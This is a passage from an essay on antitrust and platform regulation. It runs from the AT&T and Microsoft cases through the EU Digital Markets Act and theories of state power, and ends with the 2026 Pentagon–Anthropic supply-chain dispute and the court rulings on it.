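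Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other companies built on the freed patents by comparing how often later patents cited Bell's with how often they cited similar patents that Bell did not own. Other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% over the first five years, or by about 1,000 in total. Young and small companies and individual inventors increased theirs by 32%, and large, old companies by about 6%.

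But the increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A start-up could now use Bell's inventions to make a better telephone but had almost nobody to sell it to. A start-up making transistors for other purposes did not need Bell as a customer. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting the independent semiconductor industry "really get started".

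The settlement took more from Bell's owners than a break-up would have, since Bell received nothing for the licences. Yet Bell's research fell only slightly. This is weak evidence about other firms, because regulators let Bell earn a steady return on its investment with or without patent royalties.

### The break-up of AT&T

Bell kept its hold on telephone equipment until the government tried again. In 1974 the government sued, accusing it of using the local telephone networks to shut out other equipment makers and long-distance companies. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, which became seven independent "Baby Bells" two years later. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

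William Baxter, the official who insisted on the break-up, was sympathetic to free markets. He was a Stanford law professor whom President Reagan had put in charge of antitrust, and he resisted pressure from the Defense Department and others in the administration to settle the case. Easterbrook wrote in 1984 that Baxter took the new economics seriously and that a senator had called for his impeachment. Baxter believed that regulation gave Bell a reason to monopolise. States held down the price of local calls, so Bell could earn more by using the local network to favour its less regulated businesses.

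Watzinger and Schnitzer used patents to estimate how the break-up affected invention. They divided the fields within each of 75 areas of technology into those where Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 and those where it had received fewer. In digital transmission, for example, Bell had 57 patents on sending signals by varying a carrier wave, but only one on cryptography. If the break-up increased invention, patenting should have grown faster after 1981 in the first field than in the second. Patenting in the two groups of fields had followed similar trends throughout the 1970s.

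| What Watzinger and Schnitzer measured, 1982–1990 | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patents by US inventors in Bell's fields | +19.0% | 7.0% to 31.1% |
| The same, without software and data patents | +16.1% | 2.4% to 29.8% |
| Number of narrow technical categories with new patents | +7.0% | 1.2% to 12.8% |

The 19% increase amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies with no earlier patents accounted for 37% of it, and companies already inventing in the same area of technology for about half. Telecommunications companies outside the Bell System also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6%, which makes it less likely that they were just filing more patents without inventing more.

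Many people feared that breaking up AT&T would harm Bell Labs. To estimate the effect, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell with a group of companies whose combined patenting had matched Bell's before 1982. The comparison suggests that the breakup led Bell's successors to file about 107 fewer patents a year (24%), but about 16 more highly cited ones (37%). The estimated fall may be too large, because IBM makes up 49% of the comparison group, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If that led IBM to patent more, Bell would look worse by comparison.

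The study is good evidence against the claim that breaking up a leading inventor must slow invention, but weaker evidence that a break-up was necessary. The settlement also required the Baby Bells to give every long-distance company equal access and barred them from making equipment. Watzinger and Schnitzer cannot separate the effects of these rules from the effect of the split. The economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston have argued that further regulation would have been enough. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that regulators had tried for more than 60 years to open Bell's markets by other means.

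AT&T's local companies had long operated under state regulation and faced almost no local competition, so the case does not refute the idea that markets correct themselves. A liberal can consistently support separating such a monopoly from businesses that face competition while opposing the break-up of a firm that won its customers in an open market.

AT&T is the only monopolist broken up under section 2 of the Sherman Act in the past hundred years. The confidence intervals reflect variation among dozens of technical fields, but all of those fields went through the same break-up. If something else boosted telecommunications in 1982, the effect would appear in all of them at once, and the intervals would not capture it. Patenting rose after both the Standard Oil and AT&T cases, but if unrelated events were as likely to raise it as to lower it, there would be a one-in-four chance of it rising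 after both.

Standard and Bell also both used infrastructure they controlled, Standard's pipelines and Bell's local lines, against rivals in neighbouring markets. The results of their breakups are therefore more relevant to separating Google's ad exchange from its ad server than to separating Instagram from Facebook, which offer similar services to the same people.

A wrong break-up may be easier to undo than Easterbrook assumes. Exxon and Mobil, two of Standard Oil's successors, merged in 1999. One of the Baby Bells bought several others, and in 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its name. These mergers could mean that the original companies had been efficient, or that their successors wanted market power back. Either way, the courts had not permanently settled the structure of those industries.

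### IBM and Microsoft

IBM sold about 70% of America's large computers when the government sued it in January 1969. The case dragged on for 13 years before Baxter dropped it as having no merit. Personal computers then weakened IBM's dominance, which the lawsuit had failed to do, and by the early 1990s IBM was reporting record losses. This is probably the best argument for patience, because a court that spent the 1980s dividing up the mainframe business would have been restructuring a market that was becoming less important.

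The lawsuit may still have helped IBM's competitors. In 1969, partly because of legal pressure, IBM began to sell software separately from its machines, which made it easier for independent software companies to compete. In 1981 it let Microsoft keep the right to sell the operating system for IBM's personal computer to other manufacturers. Some historians think fear of antitrust trouble made IBM less aggressive with suppliers like Microsoft, but IBM was also in a hurry to release the computer.

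The Justice Department next sued Microsoft, in 1998. By then, Windows and the earlier MS-DOS had run more than 90% of standard personal computers for about a decade. Windows had a strong indirect network effect because most software worked only on it. Netscape's web browser threatened to weaken this effect because programs that ran in a browser could work on any computer. Microsoft used its contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape away from users.

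The Microsoft case divided economists and lawyers much as the Google cases do now. The Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, published a June 1999 open letter in which 240 economists called high-technology markets among the most competitive in the world. Levy (1999), in *Microsoft Redux*, accused rival executives of using politics to seek what they had failed to win from customers. Joel Klein (2000), then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, defended the suit's legal basis in *Rethinking Antitrust Policies for the New Economy* and compared the Sherman Act's core principles to those of the Constitution.

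In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for everything else. A year later the appeals court in Washington agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but reversed the break-up order. Jackson had held no hearing on evidence about remedies, had not explained how a split would help, and had given secret interviews to reporters during the trial. The court also required a clearer causal link between a company's illegal conduct and its monopoly before any break-up, a standard that later helped Google keep Chrome.

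In September 2001, the new Bush administration stopped seeking to break up Microsoft. The company instead agreed to rules that barred it from punishing computer makers for promoting rival software and required it to share technical information so that other programs could work with Windows. The rules expired in 2011.

Friedman predicted that the industry would look quite different by the time the case ended, and he was right. Google led in search, Apple and Google led in phones, and Microsoft struggled in both. His prediction that regulation would grow steadily was less accurate, since the Justice Department did not bring another monopoly case against a large technology platform until 2020.

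Some defenders of the lawsuit against Microsoft think it gave Google room to grow, because Microsoft might otherwise have used Windows and its browser to block Google's search engine. This is plausible but impossible to test. Microsoft might have been slow to see the importance of search and phones anyway, and nobody knows whether two smaller companies split from Microsoft would have done better.

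These cases cannot show how long a typical leader lasts, because governments rarely sue firms that fade quickly. MySpace, for example, never faced a break-up suit. The cases are more useful for judging a firm that has already led for a decade or more, though the answer depends on whether one counts its power over the wider industry or its hold on its original market. IBM lost its leadership of the computer industry about ten years after the government dropped its case, close to the break-even point in the example based on Easterbrook's argument. Yet it still dominates mainframes, and Windows still runs most desktop computers a quarter of a century after the appeals court overturned the order to split Microsoft. Both companies have kept their original markets long after losing their power over the wider industry.

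## Can rules set in advance and mandatory sharing keep platform markets open?

The lawsuits against IBM and Microsoft took so long that the computer industry had changed by the time they ended. Since 2022 the European Union, Britain and Japan have passed laws that set rules for the largest platforms in advance, so that regulators can act sooner. In the EU, for example, the regulator has to show only that a firm on its list broke one of the rules. It does not have to define a market or prove that a particular contract harmed competition.

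Google's treatment of rival shopping sites allows a fairly direct comparison of the two methods. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into it in 2010 and decided the case in 2017, and Google's last appeal failed in 2024. Under the new law, the Commission opened a case about similar conduct in March 2024 and decided it 28 months later. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google Search ranks Google's own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than competing ones. The second case was probably easier because of the first, and Google can still appeal.

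### How the Digital Markets Act works

The EU's Digital Markets Act has applied since May 2023. It covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, app stores, social networks and cloud computing. The Commission normally designates a firm as a "gatekeeper" for one of these services if it meets three tests:

- The firm has had annual revenue of at least €7.5 billion in the EU for three years, or is worth at least €75 billion, and offers the service in at least three EU countries.
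- The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 business users a year.
- The service has had that many users in each of the past three years.

The firm then has six months to comply. It can argue that a service meets the numerical thresholds without being an important gateway, as Microsoft successfully did for Bing. In April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 services between them, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The seven are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta, and Microsoft.

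Many of the duties correspond to a cause of quasi-monopoly.

| Duty | What it is meant to weaken |
|---|---|
| Let users change defaults and choose a browser or search engine | Inattention |
| Let users take their data elsewhere | Switching costs |
| Let rival messaging apps connect | Network effects |
| Share search data with other search engines | The data feedback loop |
| Ask before combining a person's data from several services | Data advantages across markets |
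| Do not favour the firm's own services in rankings | Expansion into neighbouring markets |
| Let app makers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere | Control over the businesses that use a platform |

A gatekeeper cannot excuse a violation by showing that its conduct was efficient. This saves time, but the rules will sometimes forbid useful conduct, which was Easterbrook's worry about broad bans.

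The Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeating a violation. After three violations in eight years, it can order the firm to sell part of its business. The actual fines have been much smaller. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app makers could tell their customers, and Meta €200 million for making users either accept personalised ads or pay. In July 2026 it fined Google for the first time under the Act, €890 million for favouring its own search services and restricting app developers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*. It did so despite the threat of new American tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

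The €890 million fine is a weak deterrent because Google earns that much from advertising in about a day. The threat of further penalties may matter more. Rao's *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (2026) reports that Google had 60 days to comply before it risked recurring penalties. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reports that regulators praised Google's progress and that the company would probably avoid more fines.

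### Cloud computing, AI and other countries' laws

On December 8, 2026, news outlets reported that the Commission had designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure as gatekeepers. They are the first cloud services designated under the Act (Kitson, 2026, *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*). Neither met the numerical tests, which suit services with millions of individual users better than services sold to businesses. But the Act also lets the Commission use its own judgement to designate a firm that has a significant effect on the EU market, runs an important gateway and holds a lasting position.

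The European Commission explained its reasoning in June in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). High switching costs appeared to lock customers in, and Amazon and Microsoft seemed to have invested far more than their competitors. The two firms' AI tools had also become decisive when businesses chose a cloud provider.

Cloud computing is not a quasi-monopoly, so these designations show that the Act can cover markets before they become quasi-monopolies, which American monopoly law mostly cannot do. But designating firms by judgement also gives officials more say over which ones to regulate.

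The Commission has not designated any chatbot or AI model. Many respondents to its review wanted the rules to cover AI more fully, but the Commission chose to focus on enforcing existing duties, as Kirkwood (2026) explains in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. Those duties already apply when a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service such as Google Search. The Act also covers virtual assistants, and the Commission is considering whether some AI services belong in that category.

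Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 leaves more to the regulator's judgement. The Competition and Markets Authority investigates whether a firm has entrenched market power in a particular activity, then writes rules for that firm alone. In October 2025 it designated Google for search, and Apple and Google for their phone platforms. These rules should fit each firm better, but they take longer to introduce. Japan's smartphone law, in full force since December 2025, covers only operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. It applies to Apple and Google, and lets them restrict access for reasons such as security and privacy.

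### What has changed for users

The Commission concluded in its April review that the Act was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment. But the Commission enforces the Act and had only two years of results to judge, so independent measurements deserve more weight.

The best measurements of choice screens come from earlier interventions that followed antitrust cases. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimate that changes to default settings lowered Google's share by less than 1 percentage point in Europe and by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey. They attribute the difference to the number of users each intervention reached, its design and the local market. Russia, for example, had a strong local search engine, Yandex. The European effect is about as small as the one Allcott and colleagues simulated for the United States.

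Poor design may have weakened the European choice screen. From 2020, it appeared only when people set up a new Android phone, and rival search engines had to bid for places on it. They paid only when someone chose them, and Ostrovsky's *Choice Screen Auctions* shows that this distorted the bidding. Suppose one search engine earns $10 per user, and 10% of people who see it choose it. Another earns $4 per user, and 40% choose it. Each appearance on the screen is worth $1 to the first and $1.60 to the second. But when they bid an amount to pay each time someone chooses them, the first can offer up to $10 and the second only $4, so the less popular search engine wins the place. Google stopped charging in 2021.

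A better-designed choice screen might still do little for rivals in the long run. In the model in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, choice screens help users at first but leave the weaker search engine with too few users to learn from. Decarolis and Li, in *Regulating Online Search in the EU*, find in theory that choice screens work better alongside measures that improve search quality and let users move their data. The Digital Markets Act combines these measures, but its requirement to share search data has had little effect so far. Google offered its competitors a dataset, but almost none took it up. They complained about its price, its narrow scope and how much detail Google had removed to protect privacy.

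Browser makers report larger changes since new choice screens arrived in March 2024. Aloha, a small browser, said its new users rose by 250%, and Mozilla said daily use of Firefox on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. A small browser can grow this fast without taking much from Chrome or Safari. If one gained 10,000 users a month before, a 250% rise would bring it 35,000 a month, in a market of hundreds of millions of people. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) notes that there is still little evidence on whether choice screens can change market outcomes.

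Apple had to allow other app stores on the iPhone for the first time, and at least five have opened in the EU. Small details of the installation process mattered a lot. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, reported that 65% of people who tried to install its store gave up. After Apple simplified the steps in July 2025, only 25% did.

The Act has also imposed compliance costs on gatekeepers, which the Commission acknowledges but expects to fall as firms design new products with the rules in mind. It has hurt some other businesses too. When Google removed some of its own travel and shopping links, comparison websites gained visibility at the expense of hotels and shops. Trade associations reported that some hotels lost 20% to 30% of their web traffic or direct sales. These groups want the rules changed, but their figures show that equal treatment for one kind of business can disadvantage another.

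European users have waited longer for some features. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, reached iPhones in the EU about five months after its American release. Apple also held back iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, and blamed the Act's interoperability duties. Google's AI summaries arrived in Europe ten months after their American release, though privacy law and other rules may explain part of that delay. A firm that opposes a law also has some reason to delay features, because delays make the law's effects visible.

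### Connecting networks and moving data

Data portability lets users take their posts, contacts or purchase history to another service. It reduces switching costs but leaves network effects in place. In the earlier example of a messaging network with 100 users, perfect portability would remove the switching cost of 10, but a user would still need 30 others to move first, down from 40, so the better product could still fail.

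Interoperability works on the network effect directly, and it does not have to be complete. Suppose someone who leaves can still get a fraction k of the old network's value, because messages get through but some features do not. The new product is better by 20 and the old network is worth 49.5, so leaving alone makes sense if

20 + 49.5k > 49.5,

or if k is above about 60%. With a switching cost of 10, k has to be above about 80%. Portability and interoperability therefore work better together, and a platform could defeat a sharing rule by making the connection just poor enough.

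Evidence from the EU is still thin. Meta must let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger, starting with individual messages, then group chats and eventually calls. Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched services connected to WhatsApp in November 2025. The Commission decided it was too early to extend the duty to social networks, because connecting them is technically harder and its consultants found limited demand. Low demand is weak evidence against extending the duty, since few people have ever used a social network that connects to its rivals.

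Connecting messaging services securely is difficult. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. A connected service has to use compatible encryption and verify that each account belongs to the right person, and it also learns who is writing to whom. Signal, an app popular with privacy-conscious people, declined to connect for reasons like these.

Portability can expose people who never agreed to it, because one person's data usually include information about others. In 2014 about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz that also collected data about their friends. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information on up to 87 million people this way. A portability rule can limit this exposure by excluding friends' information, but people often need their list of contacts to start using a new network.

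A platform can also use security as an excuse to refuse access. Apple received just over 100 requests for access to features of its devices between May and December 2025, and by March 2026 it had released solutions for 22. Google had received 57 for Android and released none, though Android was already more open. Some refusals were probably justified, but outsiders can't easily tell which.

### Buterin's proposal to mandate diffusion

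Buterin would go beyond imposing duties on a few gatekeepers. He suggests several ways governments could speed up the spread of both technology and control.

The simplest approach is to require common standards. The EU has required new phones to charge through a USB-C port since the end of 2024, so any maker's charger works. Standards suit mature technology like charging ports, but a standard set too early could lock in a poor design.

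Another proposal is to limit non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor. California has refused to enforce them since 1872, and many people credit this with helping Silicon Valley's engineers spread ideas between companies. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found in 2009 that when Michigan began enforcing such clauses in 1985, its inventors changed jobs less often than those elsewhere. This is probably the easiest of Buterin's proposals to carry out, because a court only has to decline to enforce a contract. However, it might lead firms to train staff less or keep more secrets from them.

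Buterin also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on technology that a firm shares with everyone. Suppose the tax is 5% of revenue and a product brings in $10 billion a year. The firm would save $500 million a year by sharing the technology, so it would share if secrecy were worth less than that. A firm whose secrets earn it $3 billion a year would pay the tax instead. The tax would therefore open up the least valuable technology first, unless the rate were high enough to hurt firms badly. Tax officials would also have to decide how proprietary each product is.

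His last proposal is adversarial interoperability, which means connecting to a platform without its owner's permission. Examples include ad blockers, third-party printer ink and alternative apps for reading a social network. In December 2023 the start-up Beeper released an app that let Android users send messages through Apple's iMessage. Apple blocked it within days, saying the app put users' security at risk.

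The law often helps platforms stop such products. Facebook, for instance, used an American law against computer hacking to defeat Power Ventures, a company that let people see several social networks in one place. To allow adversarial interoperability, governments would mostly have to narrow their laws on computer access, copyright and contracts, which would require much less supervision than the Digital Markets Act does. But platforms could still block unwanted connections by changing their software, and a law that protected products like Beeper would have to avoid protecting companies that misuse personal data, as Cambridge Analytica did.

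### Open-weight models and public computing

Some AI developers voluntarily share their technology by releasing open-weight models. Anyone with suitable computers can keep using and adapting such a model even if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. But because the developer cannot take the model back, it cannot stop people from removing the safeguards. Users may not get the data or methods needed to build the next version, so they may still depend on a few companies for improved models.

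Training or running a large model also requires computing power, which governments can supply. Narechania and Sitaraman include public options among their proposals for AI. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund to help build up to five very large AI data centres. This is about 3% of what the three largest cloud companies and Meta expect to spend in 2026 alone. Public computers on this scale could help universities and small developers, but would not replace the commercial cloud. Many public computers also use chips from Nvidia, a dominant supplier, including Britain's Isambard-AI, which has more than 5,000 of them. Public computing can therefore spread control over models while increasing demand for Nvidia's chips.

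### Investment and the power to enforce

A duty to share can make a firm less willing to invest. Suppose a phone maker could spend €100 million on a feature that would earn it €150 million if only its own watches could use it, but €80 million if rival watches could use it from the first day. If it had to share immediately, it would do better not to build the feature, or not to release it in Europe. If a one-year head start raised the earnings to €110 million, it would build the feature. But sharing can also encourage other firms to invest, as it did when Bell had to license its patents for free. Head starts seem a sensible compromise for new features, but less so for basic functions that competitors need in order to exist.

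Rules for sharing also need a regulator that understands the products in detail. In March 2025 the Commission ordered Apple to open nine iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. It also specified how, so officials took part in designing a product.

Even a simple order can fail without close monitoring. In 2009, Microsoft agreed to show European Windows users a choice of browsers. A technical error removed the choice screen from one version of Windows between May 2011 and July 2012, affecting about 15 million users. The European Commission later fined Microsoft €561 million.

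Much of the enforcement happens in private talks between the Commission and the gatekeepers. They are often quicker than litigation, but they make it harder to see whether officials are being too lenient or asking for more than the law requires, so regulatory capture would be hardest to detect there. The Commission acknowledges strong demands for more openness.

Firms can ask the EU's courts to overturn the Commission's decisions, and Apple has challenged three of them. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, which avoids some of the delay of the American cases. But a firm may have to redesign its products to comply with an order that a court finds unlawful, perhaps years later.

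## Does restraining private power require a strong state?

The Digital Markets Act works only if Apple and Google obey the European Commission, and an antitrust ruling works only if the losing company complies. An old argument in political theory concludes that a society needs one very strong power to protect it from all the others:

1. Some private powers grow without a natural limit.
2. Only a body able to overrule them can stop this.
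3. Such a body must be stronger than they are.
4. Preventing concentrated power therefore requires concentrated power.

Critics reject different steps.

| Step | Who rejects it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schumpeter, Director, the later Friedman | New products and new firms wear down old leaders |
| 2 | Galbraith, Buterin | Organised customers and workers, or the spread of technology, can also restrain a firm |
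| 4 | Eucken, Madison, Acemoglu and Robinson | Rules, a divided government or an organised public can limit a strong state |

Few people dispute step 3, but it is easy to misread because a body can be strong without being rich. The FTC's budget was about $425 million in 2024, roughly what Google earned from advertising every 14 hours that year. The agency can still use a court order to restrain a company that size, because the company's banks, suppliers and employees would mostly side with the court.

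Other critics accept the whole argument but worry that a state strong enough to restrain large firms might work for those firms instead, or might abuse them.

### From Hobbes to the ordoliberals

Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for a strong state in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought people keep their agreements only when some power can punish them for breaking them. He argued that this power must be supreme, because any body that could overrule the sovereign would be the real sovereign. He also worried about companies, and compared corporations to worms in the entrails of the state and monopolists who gather up a country's wealth to a disease. John Locke replied in 1689 that an absolute ruler is a greater danger to people than the neighbors he is supposed to protect them from.

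The ordoliberals, a group of German economists and lawyers active from the 1930s, wanted a state that was strong but not absolute. They had grown up among cartels, in which competitors agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Cartels are weak because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the rest. But Germany's highest court ruled in 1897 that cartel agreements were enforceable contracts, so members could sue anyone who broke them. By the 1920s the country had well over a thousand cartels. This history complicates the claim that restraining private power requires a strong state, because the state had removed an existing limit on private power by enforcing these agreements.

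Walter Eucken, the leading ordoliberal, argued in 1932 that the German state had become larger and weaker at the same time. It intervened in more and more industries, but largely at their request. Alexander Rüstow made a similar case that year in a speech known as "Free Economy, Strong State". By a strong state he meant one that could refuse interest groups' demands. Both men wrote as German democracy was collapsing. Some historians find their impatience with party politics authoritarian, though Rüstow fled the Nazis in 1933.

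In *Principles of Economic Policy* (1952), Eucken argued that the state should dissolve powerful economic groups or limit what they can do, and that it should shape the rules of the economy without directing production. An independent office would break up avoidable monopolies and make unavoidable ones behave as if they had competitors. Eucken wanted to fight economic power whether or not a firm had abused it, which goes well beyond American antitrust law.

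The ordoliberals never fully explained how a state already influenced by interest groups would become strong enough to ignore them. West Germany's competition law took effect only in 1958, after years of resistance from industry, and did not cover mergers until 1973. Even then, the economics minister could approve a merger that the Federal Cartel Office had blocked. In 2002 the ministry used this power to let the energy company E.ON buy Ruhrgas, Germany's largest gas supplier, which was the kind of deal Eucken had wanted competition rules to prevent.

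### Countervailing power

John Kenneth Galbraith rejected step 2 in *American Capitalism* (1952). He thought large firms tend to provoke the growth of other large organisations that bargain with them, which he called countervailing power. For example, unions grew up in industries with a few big employers, and retail chains such as Sears forced manufacturers to cut their prices.

Suppose a manufacturer makes a tyre for $6 and sells it to small shops for $10. A chain that can threaten to buy elsewhere gets it for $7. Much of the $3 saving will reach drivers if the chain competes with other shops, but the chain can keep it if it is the only shop in town. The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith had given no good reason why a bargain between two large firms should benefit anyone else.

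Galbraith credited the state with helping the weaker side to organise, through laws such as the Wagner Act of 1935, which protected the right to form unions. Helping in this way requires less of a government than controlling firms directly, but the government must still be one that firms cannot ignore.

In 2021, Australia passed a law to make Google and Facebook bargain with news publishers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week, until the government agreed to changes, and then signed deals with publishers. When Canada passed a similar law, Meta, Facebook's owner, had little reason to bargain with publishers it could do without, so it removed news from its Canadian services in 2023 and has kept it off.

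### Decentralisers and national regulators

The 2018 *American Affairs* essay *Tech Platforms and the Knowledge Problem* describes two camps of reformers, named after rivals in the first American government. Jeffersonians want to break up the largest firms and return power to local communities. Hamiltonians accept large firms as inevitable or even useful, and want national regulators to control them. This second camp follows the early twentieth-century utility regulators, who wanted the state and the unions to be "massive enough to offer countervailing forces".

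The two camps disagree about data as well as company size. When Facebook restricted outside developers' access to its users' data, Jeffersonians suspected it of hoarding data that start-ups needed. Hamiltonians thought the data was safer in one well-regulated company than spread among many that nobody could watch.

The Jeffersonian plan still requires a strong state, even though small firms are easier to govern, because ordering a break-up takes at least as much power as regulating the same company. The two plans differ mostly in how long the government needs that power. Jeffersonians need it until the break-up is complete, and again if the pieces recombine, whereas Hamiltonian regulation requires it permanently.

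Permanent control is also harder than it looks. The essay suggests limiting a platform's cut of each transaction, much as insurance regulators often limit insurers to keeping 15% to 20% of premiums. An insurer allowed to keep 20% can charge $100 and keep $20 if medical care costs $80 per customer, but it can charge $200 and keep $40 if care costs $160. The limit then rewards the insurer for letting costs rise, so the regulator has to supervise costs too.

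The essay proposes allowing mergers that help solve real problems, such as faster transport or better health care, and blocking those that mainly add bargaining power. This is a sensible aim, but many mergers do both, so officials would have considerable discretion. The essay also mentions socialist podcasters who joked that they were happy to see Amazon take over every business, because the government could then "cut off the head" and run the economy itself. An economy with a few giant firms is indeed easier for any government to seize, including a bad one.

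### Why a strong state may abuse firms or serve them

James Madison wrote in 1788, in the *Federalist Papers*, that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. His answer was to divide it into branches whose ambitions would check one another. In 1995 the political scientist Barry Weingast restated the problem: a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. He argued that written limits on government last only if officials who break them end up worse off.

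Weingast later treated this as a coordination problem. Suppose a government wants to take $3 billion from one of two firms. Resisting costs each firm $1 billion and works only if both resist. The target would save $2 billion overall if the other firm helped. The other firm will help only if abandoning the target would raise its own risk of losing $3 billion later by more than about 33 percentage points. If the two are competitors, it may even profit from staying out. A clear, published limit on the government makes resistance more likely, because each firm can see when officials cross it and expects the other to see it too.

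Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) describes the danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Suppose a rule raises four firms' profits by $25 million each and costs 100 million customers $1.50 each. The rule does $50 million more harm than good, but each firm has a strong reason to lobby for it and each customer has little reason to object. Stigler's examples included the American airline regulator, which had not let any new company fly the main routes since 1938.

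Yet Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most of the large ones, and later closed the agency that had regulated them. Governments can therefore sometimes reverse regulatory capture, though in this case it had lasted 40 years.

Rules can favour large firms even when nobody intends it. *How Liberal-Democratic Governments Can Act Now*, the conclusion of a book on platform governance, warns of "regulatory moats", rules so burdensome that only established companies can afford to comply. It also warns that politicians use the threat of regulation to make platforms serve their party, and gives India's government as an example.

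When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing of advanced AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei has said that concentrating AI through regulation or distributing it widely is a "false choice", and noted that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Regulation can either entrench leading companies or restrain them, and the details of a rule matter more than the motives of the people proposing it. A testing rule that exempts small developers protects the leaders much less than one that applies to everybody.

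In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the state and the public can gain power together, whereas Hobbes and many of his critics assume that whatever power the state gains, the public loses. A more capable state gives citizens more reason to organise, and organised citizens make the state provide more. They cite ancient Athens, where Solon's reforms strengthened public institutions and also freed ordinary citizens from debt slavery. In their account, countries where only one side gains power end up with either a despotic state or hardly any state at all.

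The theory is hard to use as a guide because it is easier to tell that a country was in the corridor afterward than at the time. But it supports measures that strengthen people outside government. The book on platform governance, for instance, proposes that courts refuse to enforce secrecy agreements that stop platform employees from disclosing matters of public concern. This would weaken a platform's control over information without giving officials any new power to punish it.

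### Capacity and discretion

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, while discretion is its freedom to choose what to do and to whom. A tax agency that can audit every large company but must apply published rates has plenty of capacity and little discretion. A ruler who can jail any businessman but cannot collect an income tax has little capacity and plenty of discretion.

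If a state needs only capacity to restrain firms, step 4 is much weaker, because a state can have the investigators, engineers and courts to control Google without being free to punish whomever it likes. The ordoliberals wanted a state close to this.

The two are harder to separate in practice. Rules written in advance do not cover everything, so the Commission had to use its own judgement to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Capacity also outlasts the officials who built it, so engineers hired to inspect algorithms for unfair rankings could later look for ways to bury criticism of the government. And legal limits depend on judges, who often defer to the government on national security.

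### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested all of this. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous to use and that it was too important to do without.

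On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed days later.

The Pentagon makes a version of the strong-state argument, which is that an elected government answers to voters for how it fights and a software supplier does not. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank that supports the administration, stresses the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But the government could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from.

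Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason for the government's action | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
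| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but objected to the use of what it called sovereign power to make an example of one. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo that did not explain why milder measures would not work. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The day after the formal decision, the Pentagon's lead negotiator told Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

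The D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivery, and that these had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. This is compatible with the California court's findings, since a supplier can shape a model in advance and still have no control over it afterward. The California court added that one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

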